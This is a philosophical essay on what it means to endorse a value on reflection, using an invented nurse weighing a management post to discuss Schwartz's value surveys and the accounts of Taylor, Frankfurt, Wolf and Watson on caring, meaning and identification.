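# Meaningful values and what it is to endorse a value on reflection

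## Wants, values and the question of reflection

Reflective endorsement is the approval that a person gives, or would give, to one of her own desires or values after examining it. Moral philosophers and philosophers of action have used the idea to explain what makes a desire a person's own, what is good for her, and why a value should guide what she does. The idea also matters to social scientists, who measure values by elicitation, meaning any procedure that gets people to state or reveal what they value. People sometimes give answers that they would take back after more thought. Developers who use language models to interview people, and who hope to guide AI systems by the results, face the same problem.

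We will use one invented example throughout. A nurse who has worked on a hospital ward for eleven years is offered a management post with better pay but no patients. That same week, she fills in a survey listing a dozen things people care about at work, and she honestly ranks career advancement first. But the thought of leaving the ward bothers her, and it still does after she hands in the survey. Is career advancement what she values most?

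The nurse could be sincere and still be wrong about what she cares about. Her conduct looks like better evidence, but it wouldn't settle the matter either. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) designed a set of questions for the European Social Survey and conceded that self-reports of values might be largely lip-service. He replied with studies in which people's reported priorities were associated with their choice of medical specialty, their occupation and how they voted. In Finland and Israel, people who liked to present themselves in a good light were no more inclined than others to report that values were important to them. That is a respectable reply to the charge of insincerity. But if the nurse takes the post, her survey answer will have predicted her behaviour very well, and she may still spend ten years thinking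 that she got her priorities wrong.

She cannot settle the question from her unease either. It might come from caring about patients more than she admitted on the form, or equally from fear of an unfamiliar job or guilt about leaving her colleagues short-staffed. To find out which, she would have to examine both the unease and her answer on the form, and she has not yet examined either.

### Preference, goal, norm and value

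Several different things could lie behind her answer, and everyday speech does not keep them apart.

A preference ranks one option above another without recording why. The nurse states one when she says, "I would rather have the management post than stay where I am." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it compares one item with another, whereas "good" applies to one item alone. In the entry's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, but the ranking doesn't include that purpose. The nurse might likewise prefer the post for its salary, its regular hours or its influence over staffing, and her ranking would be the same. In her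 survey answer, too, she ranked the phrase "career advancement" above eleven others and gave no reasons.

A goal is a state of affairs that a person aims to bring about, such as running a department by the time she is forty. It ends when she reaches it or fails to. Psychologists often use the word more broadly. According to the chapter *Psychology and Value*, most of them take values to be abstract motivational goals that hold across situations, as Schwartz's definition does. Here, "goal" means only an aim with an end point.

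A norm is a rule or shared expectation about what people in a given position ought to do. The nurse states one when she says, "People with my experience ought to move up." Schwartz distinguishes norms from values by their scope (see also Schwartz, 2022). Norms usually concern specific actions or situations, while a value such as honesty is relevant in business and sport, with family and with strangers. More important for the nurse, a person can feel pressure to follow a norm without caring about what it is meant to protect. She may have put advancement first because experienced nurses are expected to.

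A value is something a person uses to judge options and treats as worth caring about, not merely as a means to something else. The nurse expresses one when she says, "It matters to me that a frightened patient has somebody there." She uses it to judge her own shifts, a new rota and the way a colleague speaks at a bedside. The philosopher Levi Tenen describes the distinction between valuing a thing for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of other things as standard, and notes that a person can value the same thing in both ways. Career advancement could therefore also be one of her values. Schwartz includes achievement, defined as personal success through showing competence by social standards, among the ten basic values in his theory. Some people care about it for its own sake, while others want it only for practical reasons such as paying the mortgage.

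A person can want something and think well of it without valuing it. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Ke Zhang describes a woman called Peta who eats an ice cream sandwich to win a bet. Peta also judges ice cream sandwiches to be good because they are delicious and full of vitamins, but she would hardly ever get one without a bet or some other unusual circumstance. Her desire and her favourable judgement merely occur together. Zhang also describes a music lover who has a favourable judgement without the desire. She thinks death metal is a good genre, but has been to the concerts and concluded that it is not for her. The nurse could resemble either woman. Like Peta, she may want the post for the money and separately think ambition is admirable.

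Or she may hold both values. In Schwartz's theory, achievement conflicts with benevolence (concern for the welfare of the people one deals with often) because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. A nurse with both values would feel torn whichever she ranked higher. She would then hold the value she gave in the survey, and only its place at the top of her list would be in doubt.

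### Three questions in one phrase

A natural proposal is that the answer states her values if she would endorse it on reflection. This sounds like a single test, but it runs together three questions:

- Ownership: is the value hers, or does it merely happen in her, like a craving or a borrowed opinion?
- Authority: does the value give her a reason, so that she ought to let it guide her?
- Retention: would she keep the value under better conditions, with more facts perhaps, or more sleep?

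David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds and a man who is terrified of needles. Both may want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion. But the Christian Scientist identifies with her commitment and wants to keep it, whereas the man may see his fear as foreign to him and be glad to lose it. Enoch stipulates that she would lose her faith and he would lose his fear if each were fully rational. He argues that even so, overriding her refusal is a kind of assault on her self, while overriding his is not, or is much less of one.

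If that is right, a value can be fully a person's own and still fail the test of retention. Enoch relies on intuition about the cases and admits that someone might explain the intuition differently. But the two questions are separate even if his moral verdict is wrong, provided that the Christian Scientist he describes could exist, which she plainly could.

It is harder to illustrate how a person could keep a value on reflection without its being her own, but Zhang provides material for an example. Some philosophers hold that a person's values are not her own if she acquired them in a way that blocked her ability to evaluate them. Suppose the nurse's parents drilled ambition into her so thoroughly that she cannot question it. She might then reflect for a month and keep it only because she lacks the ability that could have led her to give it up. A defender of reflection will say that better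 conditions for reflection should include restoring that ability. That may be right, but "better conditions" would then have to mean much more than time and quiet.

A value can also be a person's own without having authority, that is, without giving her a good reason to act on it. On Enoch's account, a doctor who respects the Christian Scientist's refusal does so because the commitment is hers and he should respect her autonomy. He can still firmly deny that her doctrine gives her a good reason to refuse. Similarly, the nurse's friends might accept that her ambition is entirely her own and help her with the application form, but believe that she would do better to ignore the ambition.

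### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

Endorsement is actual when a person has reflected on a value and approves of it, and hypothetical when they have not reflected but would approve if they did. For example, the nurse's endorsement is actual if she spends a weekend thinking about how much advancement matters to her, talks to a former colleague who went into management, and concludes that she is content for it to matter that much.

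A survey answer does not show whether a person endorses a value on reflection. Schwartz estimates that his 21 questions take five to six minutes, or about fifteen seconds each. Each question is a short portrait of a person, such as a woman to whom being very successful is important and who likes to impress other people. The respondent ticks one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz chose this format so that people could respond without having values named as the topic. It makes the task easy, but a respondent who ticks a box has reported only a resemblance. The nurse could tick "very much like me" and wish it were not true. Her own survey asked for a ranking, as does an older instrument by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, in which people put two sets of 18 abstract values in order. A ranking also does not show whether the person approves of it.

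The nurse's answer is at most evidence of hypothetical endorsement, and the evidence may be poor, because she ticked it before reflecting and hypothetical endorsement concerns what she would think afterwards. Schwartz discusses a four-item scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the aims they choose for their country. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The item about jobs produced more of them when unemployment was high, and the item about prices produced more when inflation was high. Schwartz objects that such items pick up prevailing conditions instead of deeply rooted values. The nurse filled in her form in the week of the job offer, so her answer may also reflect her circumstances at the time.

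One worry about hypothetical endorsement is that it has never taken place. Enoch discusses the parallel worry about consent. A surgeon may want to say that an unconscious patient would have agreed to a transfusion. The standard objection, which goes back to Ronald Dworkin, is that hypothetical consent "is no consent at all", and Enoch compares it to offering a thirsty man hypothetical water. He thinks the force of the objection depends on why actual consent mattered. Sometimes it matters because people should be able to live by their deep commitments, a concern he calls nonalienation, and he thinks hypothetical consent can address it. Sometimes it matters because a decision is the person's own to make, which he calls sovereignty, and here he thinks hypothetical consent does not help. If he asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she cannot justify this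 by pointing out what he would have wanted under other conditions.

Consent is a power to change what other people may do, whereas endorsement is an attitude towards oneself. Still, the lesson about consent largely applies to endorsement too. A researcher who only wants to know what the nurse cares about most deeply may well be right to look for what she would endorse on reflection. But a hospital that moved her into management on the grounds that she would approve if she thought about it would be making a decision that belongs to her.

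Enoch also considers the suspicion that hypothetical attitudes are redundant. If the nurse would, on reflection, approve of putting patients first, she would presumably do so because they are frightened and she is good at calming them. Those reasons already count in favour of staying on the ward, so her imagined approval seems to add nothing. Enoch replies, in the case of consent, that others must respect a patient's own deep commitments rather than any particular reason. A Jehovah's Witness who refused the transfusion would have the same claim on the doctor as the Christian Scientist, despite her different doctrine, because her refusal would also express such a commitment. This reply works well for the question of how others should treat the nurse, but it does much less to show why her imagined approval should carry weight with the nurse herself, who can consider her reasons directly.

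### What an account has to specify

"She would approve if she reflected" is incomplete, and different ways of completing it can give opposite answers. Enoch imagines an unconscious, weak-willed Christian Scientist who, if he woke up and faced death, would give in and ask for a blood transfusion. This request would go against his deepest commitments, and Enoch admits that he is not sure what to make of the case. An account of reflective endorsement therefore has to answer at least five questions.

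1. Who reflects? It could be the nurse at the end of a night shift, the nurse after a month's leave, or an imagined nurse with faults of character removed.
2. On what does she reflect? She might approve of her ambition and disapprove of its rank. She might also approve of each of her values singly and dislike the person they add up to.
3. With what information? Suppose she wants the post because she believes that managers decide how many nurses work at night. If she learns that the finance department decides, she may lose all interest in the post, while her concern for patients at night stays exactly as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a homelier case, of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste until she stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities. An account that counted every such change of mind as a change of values would find changes everywhere.
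4. By what process? She could think alone, argue with a friend, answer an interviewer's questions, or try the job for six months.
5. When does it stop? She may approve on Saturday, doubt on Monday and approve again by the end of the month.

Philosophers have given partial answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's definition of a person's "ideally considered preferences" as those she would have after thoroughgoing deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning. Theories of what a fully informed person would want develop the idea much further. Arneson's definition does not specify whether a trial period in the job would count as deliberation for the nurse, or how much deliberation is thoroughgoing. The entry adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what someone's ideally considered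 preferences would be from her present preferences and circumstances.

There may also be nothing definite to work out. People often have no complete ranking of their options, and the same entry distinguishes three ways in which a gap can arise. The nurse may simply not have thought enough, in which case observation and introspection could uncover the ranking she already had. She may be able to fill the gap in several ways, with nothing in her present attitudes to determine which. Or she may be unable to fill it at all, because she cannot compare the satisfactions of the ward with those of advancement. Talk of what she "would" endorse fits the first case. In the other two, however long she reflected carefully on good information, there would still be no single ranking that the survey had got right or wrong.

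## What makes a value meaningful

Even if the nurse manages to rank advancement against the ward, her ranking would leave out a difference she probably feels between them. She would be disappointed to lose the chance of a higher salary, but if she stopped caring whether frightened patients had somebody with them, she might think she had become a worse nurse, or a worse person.

People who call one value meaningful and another shallow usually have a difference like this in mind, but they could explain it in more than one way. Charles Taylor, in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), would attribute it to a kind of judgement, and Harry Frankfurt, in *The importance of what we care about* (1982), to a kind of caring. Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), would add that the thing a person cares about has to be worth caring about. Taylor was writing about agency, Frankfurt about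 the will and Wolf about meaningful lives. None of them was trying to define a "meaningful value", so their ideas need some adapting before they apply to one line on the nurse's survey.

### Strong and weak evaluation

Charles Taylor begins from Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. He accepts this but thinks it is too coarse, because a person can evaluate her desires in very different ways.

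In weak evaluation, a person asks how much she wants each option. A traveller choosing between a holiday in the north and one in the south may think hard, picture both and work out which she would enjoy more, without considering either wish nobler. Taylor calls someone who only ever chooses this way a simple weigher. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy, in terms such as "courageous and cowardly" or "noble and base", and asks what kind of person she would be if she acted on them.

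The nurse could decide about the post as a simple weigher, comparing its better pay and lack of night shifts with having her friends on the ward, and take it because she wants it slightly more. Or she could evaluate strongly, and think that she would be abandoning people who need her for the sake of a bigger office. Strong evaluation could also favour the post. She has complained about staffing for eleven years, and she might judge it cowardly to refuse the one job that would let her do something about it.

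Taylor tells the two kinds of evaluation apart by asking why the options conflict. A simple weigher's options conflict only because circumstances stop her from having both. If the hospital offered a management post with two ward shifts a week, her problem might disappear. A nurse who sees the choice as one between loyalty and desertion cannot have both under any rota, because being loyal partly means not deserting. She might decide that the split post was not desertion, but she would then have changed her mind about what she was doing, not found a way to be loyal and disloyal at once.

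For a simple weigher, wanting something is enough to make it good, whereas a strong evaluator may want something badly and think worse of herself for it. The nurse would do so if she noticed that half the appeal of the post was being senior to a colleague she dislikes. Her standard need not be moral. Taylor's contrasts include "integrated and fragmented", and a person can look down on a life of scattered projects without thinking it wrongs anybody.

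Taylor also holds that a person's strong evaluations are tied to her identity, so losing them all would cause an identity crisis. In *Human agents as strong evaluators*, Arto Laitinen distinguishes several meanings of this claim and suggests that some so-called identity crises are not what Taylor has in mind. But he agrees that human agents with no framework of strong evaluations would be in crisis. The nurse's doubts about the post are much milder. She would be closer to such a crisis if no way of treating a patient seemed to her better or worse than any other.

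However, a person can judge something to be valuable without being moved by it. The nurse may sincerely rate patience with the dying above a good salary because everyone she trained with did, yet feel little when she is impatient. Similarly, Zhang's music lover thinks death metal is good but not for her.

### Caring

Frankfurt's notion of caring is meant to fill that gap. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he calls the notion of what people want "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He adds three more notions: what people care about, what is important to them, and what they love.

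Caring differs from wanting partly in how it lasts. A person can want a cigarette for ten seconds and never want one again, but nobody cares about something for only ten seconds. A craving can also last for years, so duration alone is not enough. Someone who cares about a thing is committed to going on wanting it, and would be inclined to revive her interest if she noticed it fading. If the nurse felt herself growing brisk with patients and took a month's leave to get her patience back, that would be a sign of caring. Because Frankfurt is interested in how caring extends into the future, Rousse compares him with Heidegger in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*. For Heidegger, care directs a person towards what she is not yet.

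Caring about something also directs a person's attention and leaves her open to loss. Frankfurt describes her as invested in what she cares about, so that she gains when it does well and suffers when it does badly. One could therefore learn a good deal about what the nurse cares about without asking her to rank anything. One could find out whether she wonders on her day off how the man in the end bed is doing, whether she would grieve if the hospital closed the ward or only look for another job, and whether it upsets her when a friend from nursing school becomes a director.

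For Frankfurt, love is a particular kind of caring. The lover wants the beloved to do well for the beloved's own sake, and accepts no substitute. Someone who wants to help the sick can satisfy that wish by helping any sick person, but a mother who loves her daughter would not trade her for another child with the same merits.

Frankfurt's most disputed claim is that caring about something makes it important to the person who cares. In a passage that Kirwin (2023) quotes in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, he says that his children are so valuable and important to him because he loves them, rather than that he loves them because he sees how valuable they are. He writes elsewhere that people "infuse the world with importance" by caring about things. Some things are important to a person for other reasons, as the state of the nurse's arteries matters to her whether or not she thinks about it.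 But if she cares about advancement, then on Frankfurt's view it is important to her, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

A 2002 paper, *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About*, challenges this inference. Caring about something may sometimes make it really important, but caring can also blind a person to what is really important to him, and then it only reinforces a false belief. The nurse might care so much about promotion that she fails to see how much the rest of her life depends on her friendships on the ward.

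Frankfurt can accept the example and keep his principle, since promotion and the friendships might both be important to her. He can also criticise what people care about, as he does with an imagined person who cares about never stepping on the cracks in the pavement. By caring, this person has made the cracks important to himself, and his error is to have given importance to something that was not worth it. Frankfurt says it was not worth it because it is not important to the person that the cracks should be important to him. This reason appeals to the person again, so whether it is enough depends on whether worth can come entirely from the person.

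### The contented Sisyphus

Like Frankfurt, Wolf speaks of "reasons of love", which she thinks belong neither to self-interest nor to morality. When she stays up all night sewing her daughter's Halloween costume, she does it for her daughter, without believing that it is good for herself or that duty requires it. She thinks people can work at philosophy, the cello or a garden in much the same spirit. But she holds that love gives meaning to a life only if its object is worthy of love, a condition Frankfurt rejects. She writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Wolf also requires that the person be able to create, protect or otherwise engage with what she loves.

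She supports the condition with a thought experiment by Richard Taylor. In the myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. Richard Taylor supposes that the gods take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Sisyphus then spends eternity doing what he most wants to do. Richard Taylor thinks this turns a wretched existence into a very good one.

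Wolf doubts it. The work no longer bores Sisyphus, but it is as futile as ever. She can imagine only two ways he could be content. Either the drug makes him see something in stone-rolling that is not there, or it dulls his mind until he no longer notices how pointless the work is. In both cases he is worse off in at least one respect than before. She thinks the first is more likely, because fulfilment as she understands it has a cognitive component. Someone who finds an activity fulfilling believes it is good in some way that does not depend on her enjoying it. A perfectly ripe peach gives intense pleasure, but people would not naturally call it fulfilling.

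Wolf's Sisyphus example is less decisive than it looks. She first tries other cases, including a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish. She concedes that some readers will not know what to think of them, and that people dislike judging other people's lives. She turns to Sisyphus to avoid that discomfort. But the gods have tampered with his mind to make him love rolling the stone, and a reader may pity him for that alone, whatever she thinks of a life spent that way. The test would be cleaner if he had come to love it unaided, but he would then be very like the man copying *War and Peace*, about whom some readers were already unsure.

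Wolf is more persuasive about worthwhile activities that don't attract the person doing them. Suppose Sisyphus hates his task but, unknown to him, the rolling stone scares off vultures that would otherwise terrorise a nearby town. His work now does some good, but it is hard to see how this makes his life more meaningful if he neither knows nor cares. The nurse could end up in a milder version of this position. She might run a department that she knows helps patients, yet feel alienated from her work.

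"Career advancement" on the survey could mean that the nurse wants only to move up, or that she wants to run a department well. Wolf would call the first a sensible thing to want but not a source of meaning, because only the nurse benefits. In the second case, she is attached to something that matters to other people too.

The attraction need not feel good. Robert Adams, one of four commentators whose essays appear in Wolf's book, describes Claus von Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, failed, and died for it. Someone who spoke to him that evening thought he looked indescribably sad. Adams still finds his last year extremely meaningful, and asks why love should not be enough without a feeling of fulfilment. Wolf largely concedes the point. She stops looking for a single feeling and allows a range of attitudes, including love and fulfilment. But she does not accept that love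 alone is enough, because a housewife can love her family and still feel that the life she leads for them is empty. A nurse who goes home miserable after a death on the ward may therefore have had a thoroughly meaningful day, so a job satisfaction questionnaire would be a poor way to measure meaning.

### Must worth be independent of the person?

Wolf requires two kinds of independence. The first is straightforward and concerns who benefits. A nurse's help is good for her patient, while a walk in the woods is good only for the walker. The second is more controversial and concerns the standard for judging whether a project is worthwhile. Wolf holds that a person can be wrong about whether her project is worthwhile, so her thinking it worthwhile cannot be what makes it worthwhile.

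Two of her commentators argue that she can do without this second kind. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly says that no normal adult is completely satisfied by a goldfish. People who claim to be are usually mistaken about plain facts, such as how much a pet understands, or they have needs that a fish cannot meet, perhaps for friendship or for getting better at something difficult. Arpaly contrasts them with a child with an intellectual disability, living in an institution, who learns with great effort to keep goldfish. He works at the edge of his abilities and people come to see his fish, so he gets from the fish what a grown woman would need a much bigger project to get. Arpaly thinks that facts about what fulfils human beings explain both cases without any appeal to objective value.

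The psychologist Jonathan Haidt reaches a similar conclusion from research on "vital engagement", a relationship to the world that combines absorption with a sense of significance. His example is a shy student who took up riding as a child. By the time he taught her, she had studied the history of horses, made most of her close friends through riding and chosen her university for its riding team. He says lawn-mower racing does not lead to a life like that. He also worries that her riding might count as worthless under a theory of objective value, if anyone ever found one, because it does nothing for the rest of the world.

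Wolf replies that Arpaly and Haidt have quietly redefined fulfilment, from a feeling to the exercise of human capacities and the meeting of human needs. She asks what is so good about that, and whether it would still confer meaning if human nature were belligerent. She also asks whether doing something wonderful that had no connection with a person's nature would add no meaning to her life. A person can ask whether her life has been good for her and whether it is one to be proud of, and Wolf thinks an account built on needs addresses only the first question. On the student, she says that nobody has the authority to declare another person's pursuit worthless. But she sees no harm in a rider asking whether riding is worth devoting a life to, since everyone thinks it proper for philosophers to ask this about philosophy.

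Wolf then concedes that caring about something can help to make it valuable. There is nothing especially valuable in one group of people trying to throw a ball through a hoop while another group tries to stop them. But once people take an interest in basketball, they develop skills, form friendships and coach children, and the interest gains a value it didn't have at first. She suspects that the student's riding has acquired value in this way. This brings her closer to Frankfurt than her formula suggests. They still disagree because Wolf thinks the caring has to lead to something, and it may not. Sisyphus could devote himself to his task for years without giving it the kind of value that basketball has acquired.

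Charles Taylor has a separate argument against the idea that people simply create their values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who was torn between staying with his mother and going off to fight. Sartre held that the young man could only choose. Taylor objects that if choosing gave each claim on him its force, the young man could escape his dilemma by un-choosing one of them, and he is in agony because he cannot. The nurse likewise cannot just decide that her patients have no claim on her. But the argument works better against Sartre than against Frankfurt, who thinks that caring is often involuntary. On Frankfurt's view, the nurse's caring could give the claim its force, and she still could not drop the claim at will because she cannot stop caring at will.

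Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory account of independent worth and calls the matter an unsolved problem in philosophy. If one person's approval cannot make a thing valuable, she sees no reason why the approval of five thousand should. She finds an appeal to an ideally perceptive and well-informed judge more promising, but either the judge's approval makes the thing valuable, which needs explaining, or it only tracks a value that remains unexplained. The lack of an account weakens her case but does not refute it, since people can recognise mistakes about value, including their own past ones, before they have a theory of value.

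John Koethe, a philosopher and poet, adds that even someone who accepts independent worth may be unable to tell whether she has achieved it. Raymond Roussel, a French writer little read but admired by some very good writers, told his psychiatrist that he was the equal of Dante and Shakespeare. Koethe argues that an ambitious artist cannot easily distinguish her own success from delusion. The nurse can more easily tell whether she has succeeded, because she can see whether a patient calms down.

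Kirwin holds that people who care about different things can all be right, even if what they care about has independent worth. She asks the reader to imagine several people entering a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the paper recycling, a botanist notices rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. They notice different things because they have different expertise, and everything they notice is really there. Kirwin suggests that people have expertise in values too, which they get from upbringing, temperament and luck. Parents who adore their own children are especially well placed to see something that is really there. Someone who is blind to the charms of opera is missing something, as a colour-blind person is, but neither is mistaken.

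So the nurse and a friend who went happily into management might both be seeing well. Kirwin adds that some kinds of expertise may be incompatible. She suspects that learning to love opera properly would weaken her socialist commitments. Similarly, a nurse who learned to see a hospital as its managers do might notice less of what happens at the bedside.

Kirwin argues only that reasonable differences do not disprove the view that values exist independently of people's attitudes. I think she succeeds, but her argument does not help with Sisyphus. In a footnote she says that a student who sees small pink elephants among the orchids has no special expertise in pink elephants. To know whether Sisyphus is more like the botanist or the student, we would already have to know whether there is anything to see in stone-rolling.

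### People who cannot say what they value

Charles Taylor credits the strong evaluator with "articulacy and depth" that the simple weigher lacks. An obvious objection is that someone can hold a deep value without being articulate about it. A healthcare assistant might sit with dying patients after her shift for thirty years and, when asked why, shrug and say that somebody has to. If strong evaluation requires a rich vocabulary of worth, she counts as a simple weigher, while a consultant who lectures on compassion and goes home at five counts as deep, which cannot be right.

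The best reply separates having a strong evaluation from being able to state it. In 1994, answering his critics, Taylor said that a person can act from a strong evaluation she has never articulated or critically reflected on, as long as she senses that some desires or aims are higher than others. The assistant plainly senses this, since she winces when a doctor talks across a patient and is still ashamed of the night she left early. Kirwin makes a parallel point with a television detective, Jonathan Creek, who often spots the vital detail without being able to say what he has spotted. Wolf, too, thinks that someone who leads a meaningful life may never need to think about its meaning.

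Conceding that strong evaluation needs no words makes it harder to distinguish from caring. The assistant's shame helps to show the difference. A person who cares about something grieves when she loses it, but shame also involves the thought, however dim, that she has fallen short of something. The supporter of a losing football team, for example, grieves without feeling ashamed.

Words still matter, because Taylor believes that putting an evaluation into words can alter it. If a sympathetic interviewer helped the assistant say that she was "protecting people's dignity", she might recognise what she had always felt, but also start to feel something slightly different.

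### What a report would be a report of

Suppose the nurse says that career advancement is her most meaningful value. On Charles Taylor's view, she is reporting a judgement of worth. She means that advancing is a better way to live, or that she would think less of herself if she stayed where she was. We might test this by asking whom she admires and what she would be ashamed of, but not by asking how strongly she wants the post.

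On Frankfurt's view, she is reporting a pattern of caring that spans years, and her feelings that week are only a small sample of it. She has no special authority about much of this pattern. Her husband may know better than she does what she talks about at dinner, and she may learn more about what she cares about from a future disappointment than either of them knows now.

On Wolf's view, someone who calls advancement meaningful is reporting her attachment to it and also claiming that it merits the attachment. A researcher can ask her about the attachment and whether she believes the claim, but asking how she feels can't establish whether the claim is true. When eliciting values, it would usually be sensible to leave that question open and count a value as meaningful to someone when she cares about it and believes it is worth caring about.

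Even this modest version is hard to identify by asking people directly. Arpaly points out that people who act for the love of art act for the sake of art, not to have meaningful lives. She thinks that a man who helps his wife because loving her gives his life meaning has had one thought too many. The nurse at a bedside is likewise thinking about the patient. Asking her what gives her life meaning turns her attention to herself, and she may well give whatever answer sounds most suitable. She could tick "career advancement" because she admires ambition but cares little about her own advancement, or because she cares intensely about advancing but thinks it rather petty.

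## What makes a desire a person's own

A nurse who cares intensely about advancing in her career, but thinks this rather petty, might say that her ambition is not really her. People say the same about cravings, phobias and sudden fits of spite. They do have these states, but they are denying what philosophers call identification, the relation that makes a desire a person's own.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, compares such desires to a muscle spasm, which occurs in someone's body without his moving it. He imagines a father who loves his son but suddenly, for no apparent reason, has a desire to kill him. The desire is real, and firing a pistol at the son might well satisfy it. Frankfurt holds that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of whether to accept it as a candidate for satisfaction or reject it outright. He finds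 preposterous the conclusion some philosophers would draw, that the father has at least a weak reason to fire, which much stronger reasons outweigh. If Frankfurt is right, the nurse has to settle which desires are hers before she weighs the post against the ward, and her wish to be senior to a colleague she dislikes might not count in that decision at all.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt gave his best-known account of identification in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). It starts from first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, such as the nurse's desire to take the post. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The nurse might want to want the post, perhaps because her husband thinks she lacks drive.

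A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might prudently make sure that he can't. By contrast, another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition. The nurse has one if she wants her desire for the post to determine the answer she gives the hospital.

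Frankfurt's three drug addicts show the difference between how strong a desire is and whether it is a person's own. Their bodies crave the drug equally and all three give in every time, so their cravings and conduct alone cannot distinguish them. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants his desire to abstain to win, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he never considers which of his desires he wants to win, and Frankfurt thinks he is no different from an animal in this respect. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The craving moves him partly because he wants it to, so Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it, even though he could not stop if he tried.

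Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, without serious thought and on any basis or none. So on his 1971 account, a desire could be a person's own even if they had never examined it, whereas reflective endorsement also requires examining it.

### The regress

Suppose the nurse's ambition is hers because she wants it to move her. She may have got that second-order desire from her husband. She then seems to need a third-order desire to make the second hers, and a fourth to make the third hers. And if some desire in the series can be hers without a higher-order desire, it is unclear why her original ambition could not have been.

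Frankfurt saw this difficulty and replied that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, and no question about them remains. If someone asks the nurse whether she wants to want her ambition to move her, she can answer that she has made up her mind and the question doesn't arise.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a person could not be a wanton about her second-order desires. She might have several that conflict and not care which wins, just as the wanton addict does not care which of his cravings wins. Second-order desires are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict gives none of the competing desires special standing. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider desires of a still higher order, Watson thinks it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the commitment is what makes a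 desire her own, and the orders of desire don't help explain this.

The philosopher Adrian Piper adds that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains open. If the nurse has good reasons to doubt her approval of her ambition, she will still have them after deciding to stop thinking about it.

### Values as judgements of worth

Watson proposes that a person's standpoint consists of her judgements about what is worth doing. Desires can arise without any such judgement. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without placing any value on the child's death, even a small one that her other values outweigh.

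Watson thinks a person can be estranged from a lasting desire in the same way. He contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has concluded that a celibate life would be the most fulfilling for him, but he sees some good in sex and counts its absence as a loss. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. The nurse could likewise ask whether, if she turned down the post, she would be giving up something good for something better or only resisting a temptation.

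Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, describe as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He adds "cool" because a desire can distort a person's judgement while it lasts. The nurse may think management supremely worthwhile only in the week of the offer. People can also mistake the effects of their upbringing for their own judgement. Someone whose parents taught her that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it, and say that it is wicked, long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Watson says her aversion is not one of her values. The nurse's feeling that experienced people ought to move up could be of the same kind.

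This account avoids a regress of higher-order desires because the nurse starts by asking whether running a department is worth doing, not which of her desires she should act on. If she decides that it is, the same considerations give her reason to want her desire for the post to move her to act. Her second-order volition therefore follows from the judgement and does not give it authority. She can still question one of her values, but only by relying on others. If she stepped back from all of them at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge anything.

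In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that Watson only moves the regress from desires to values, since he does not explain what entitles a person to trust her own judgements of worth. This objection is serious if Watson needs the nurse's values to be rational, but less so if he needs them only to be hers, because a person's own values can be foolish.

Watson conceded in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) that people can also identify with something they do not judge best. The nurse might judge that management would be more worthwhile, since a manager could improve staffing on every ward, and still gladly stay with her patients. She would not feel compelled to stay or wish to be rid of her attachment to them. The 1975 account would implausibly treat that attachment as an obstacle to what she most wants.

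### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt returned to the regress in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988), first published in 1987. He considers someone who adds up figures and then checks the total. The check could be wrong too, and so could a check of the check. But the person does not stop arbitrarily if he is confident of the answer or thinks that more checking is not worth the trouble. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he decides that no further checking is warranted. The nurse could likewise finish thinking about her ambition without going through infinitely many desires.

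The comparison with checking a sum explains how a person can stop reflecting on a desire better than it explains what stopping achieves. A man who stops checking too early may have the wrong total, because the figures have a sum whatever he decides. But Frankfurt thinks that a person's decision to identify with a desire helps to make it hers. If so, it is hard to see what the nurse could be confident of before she decides.

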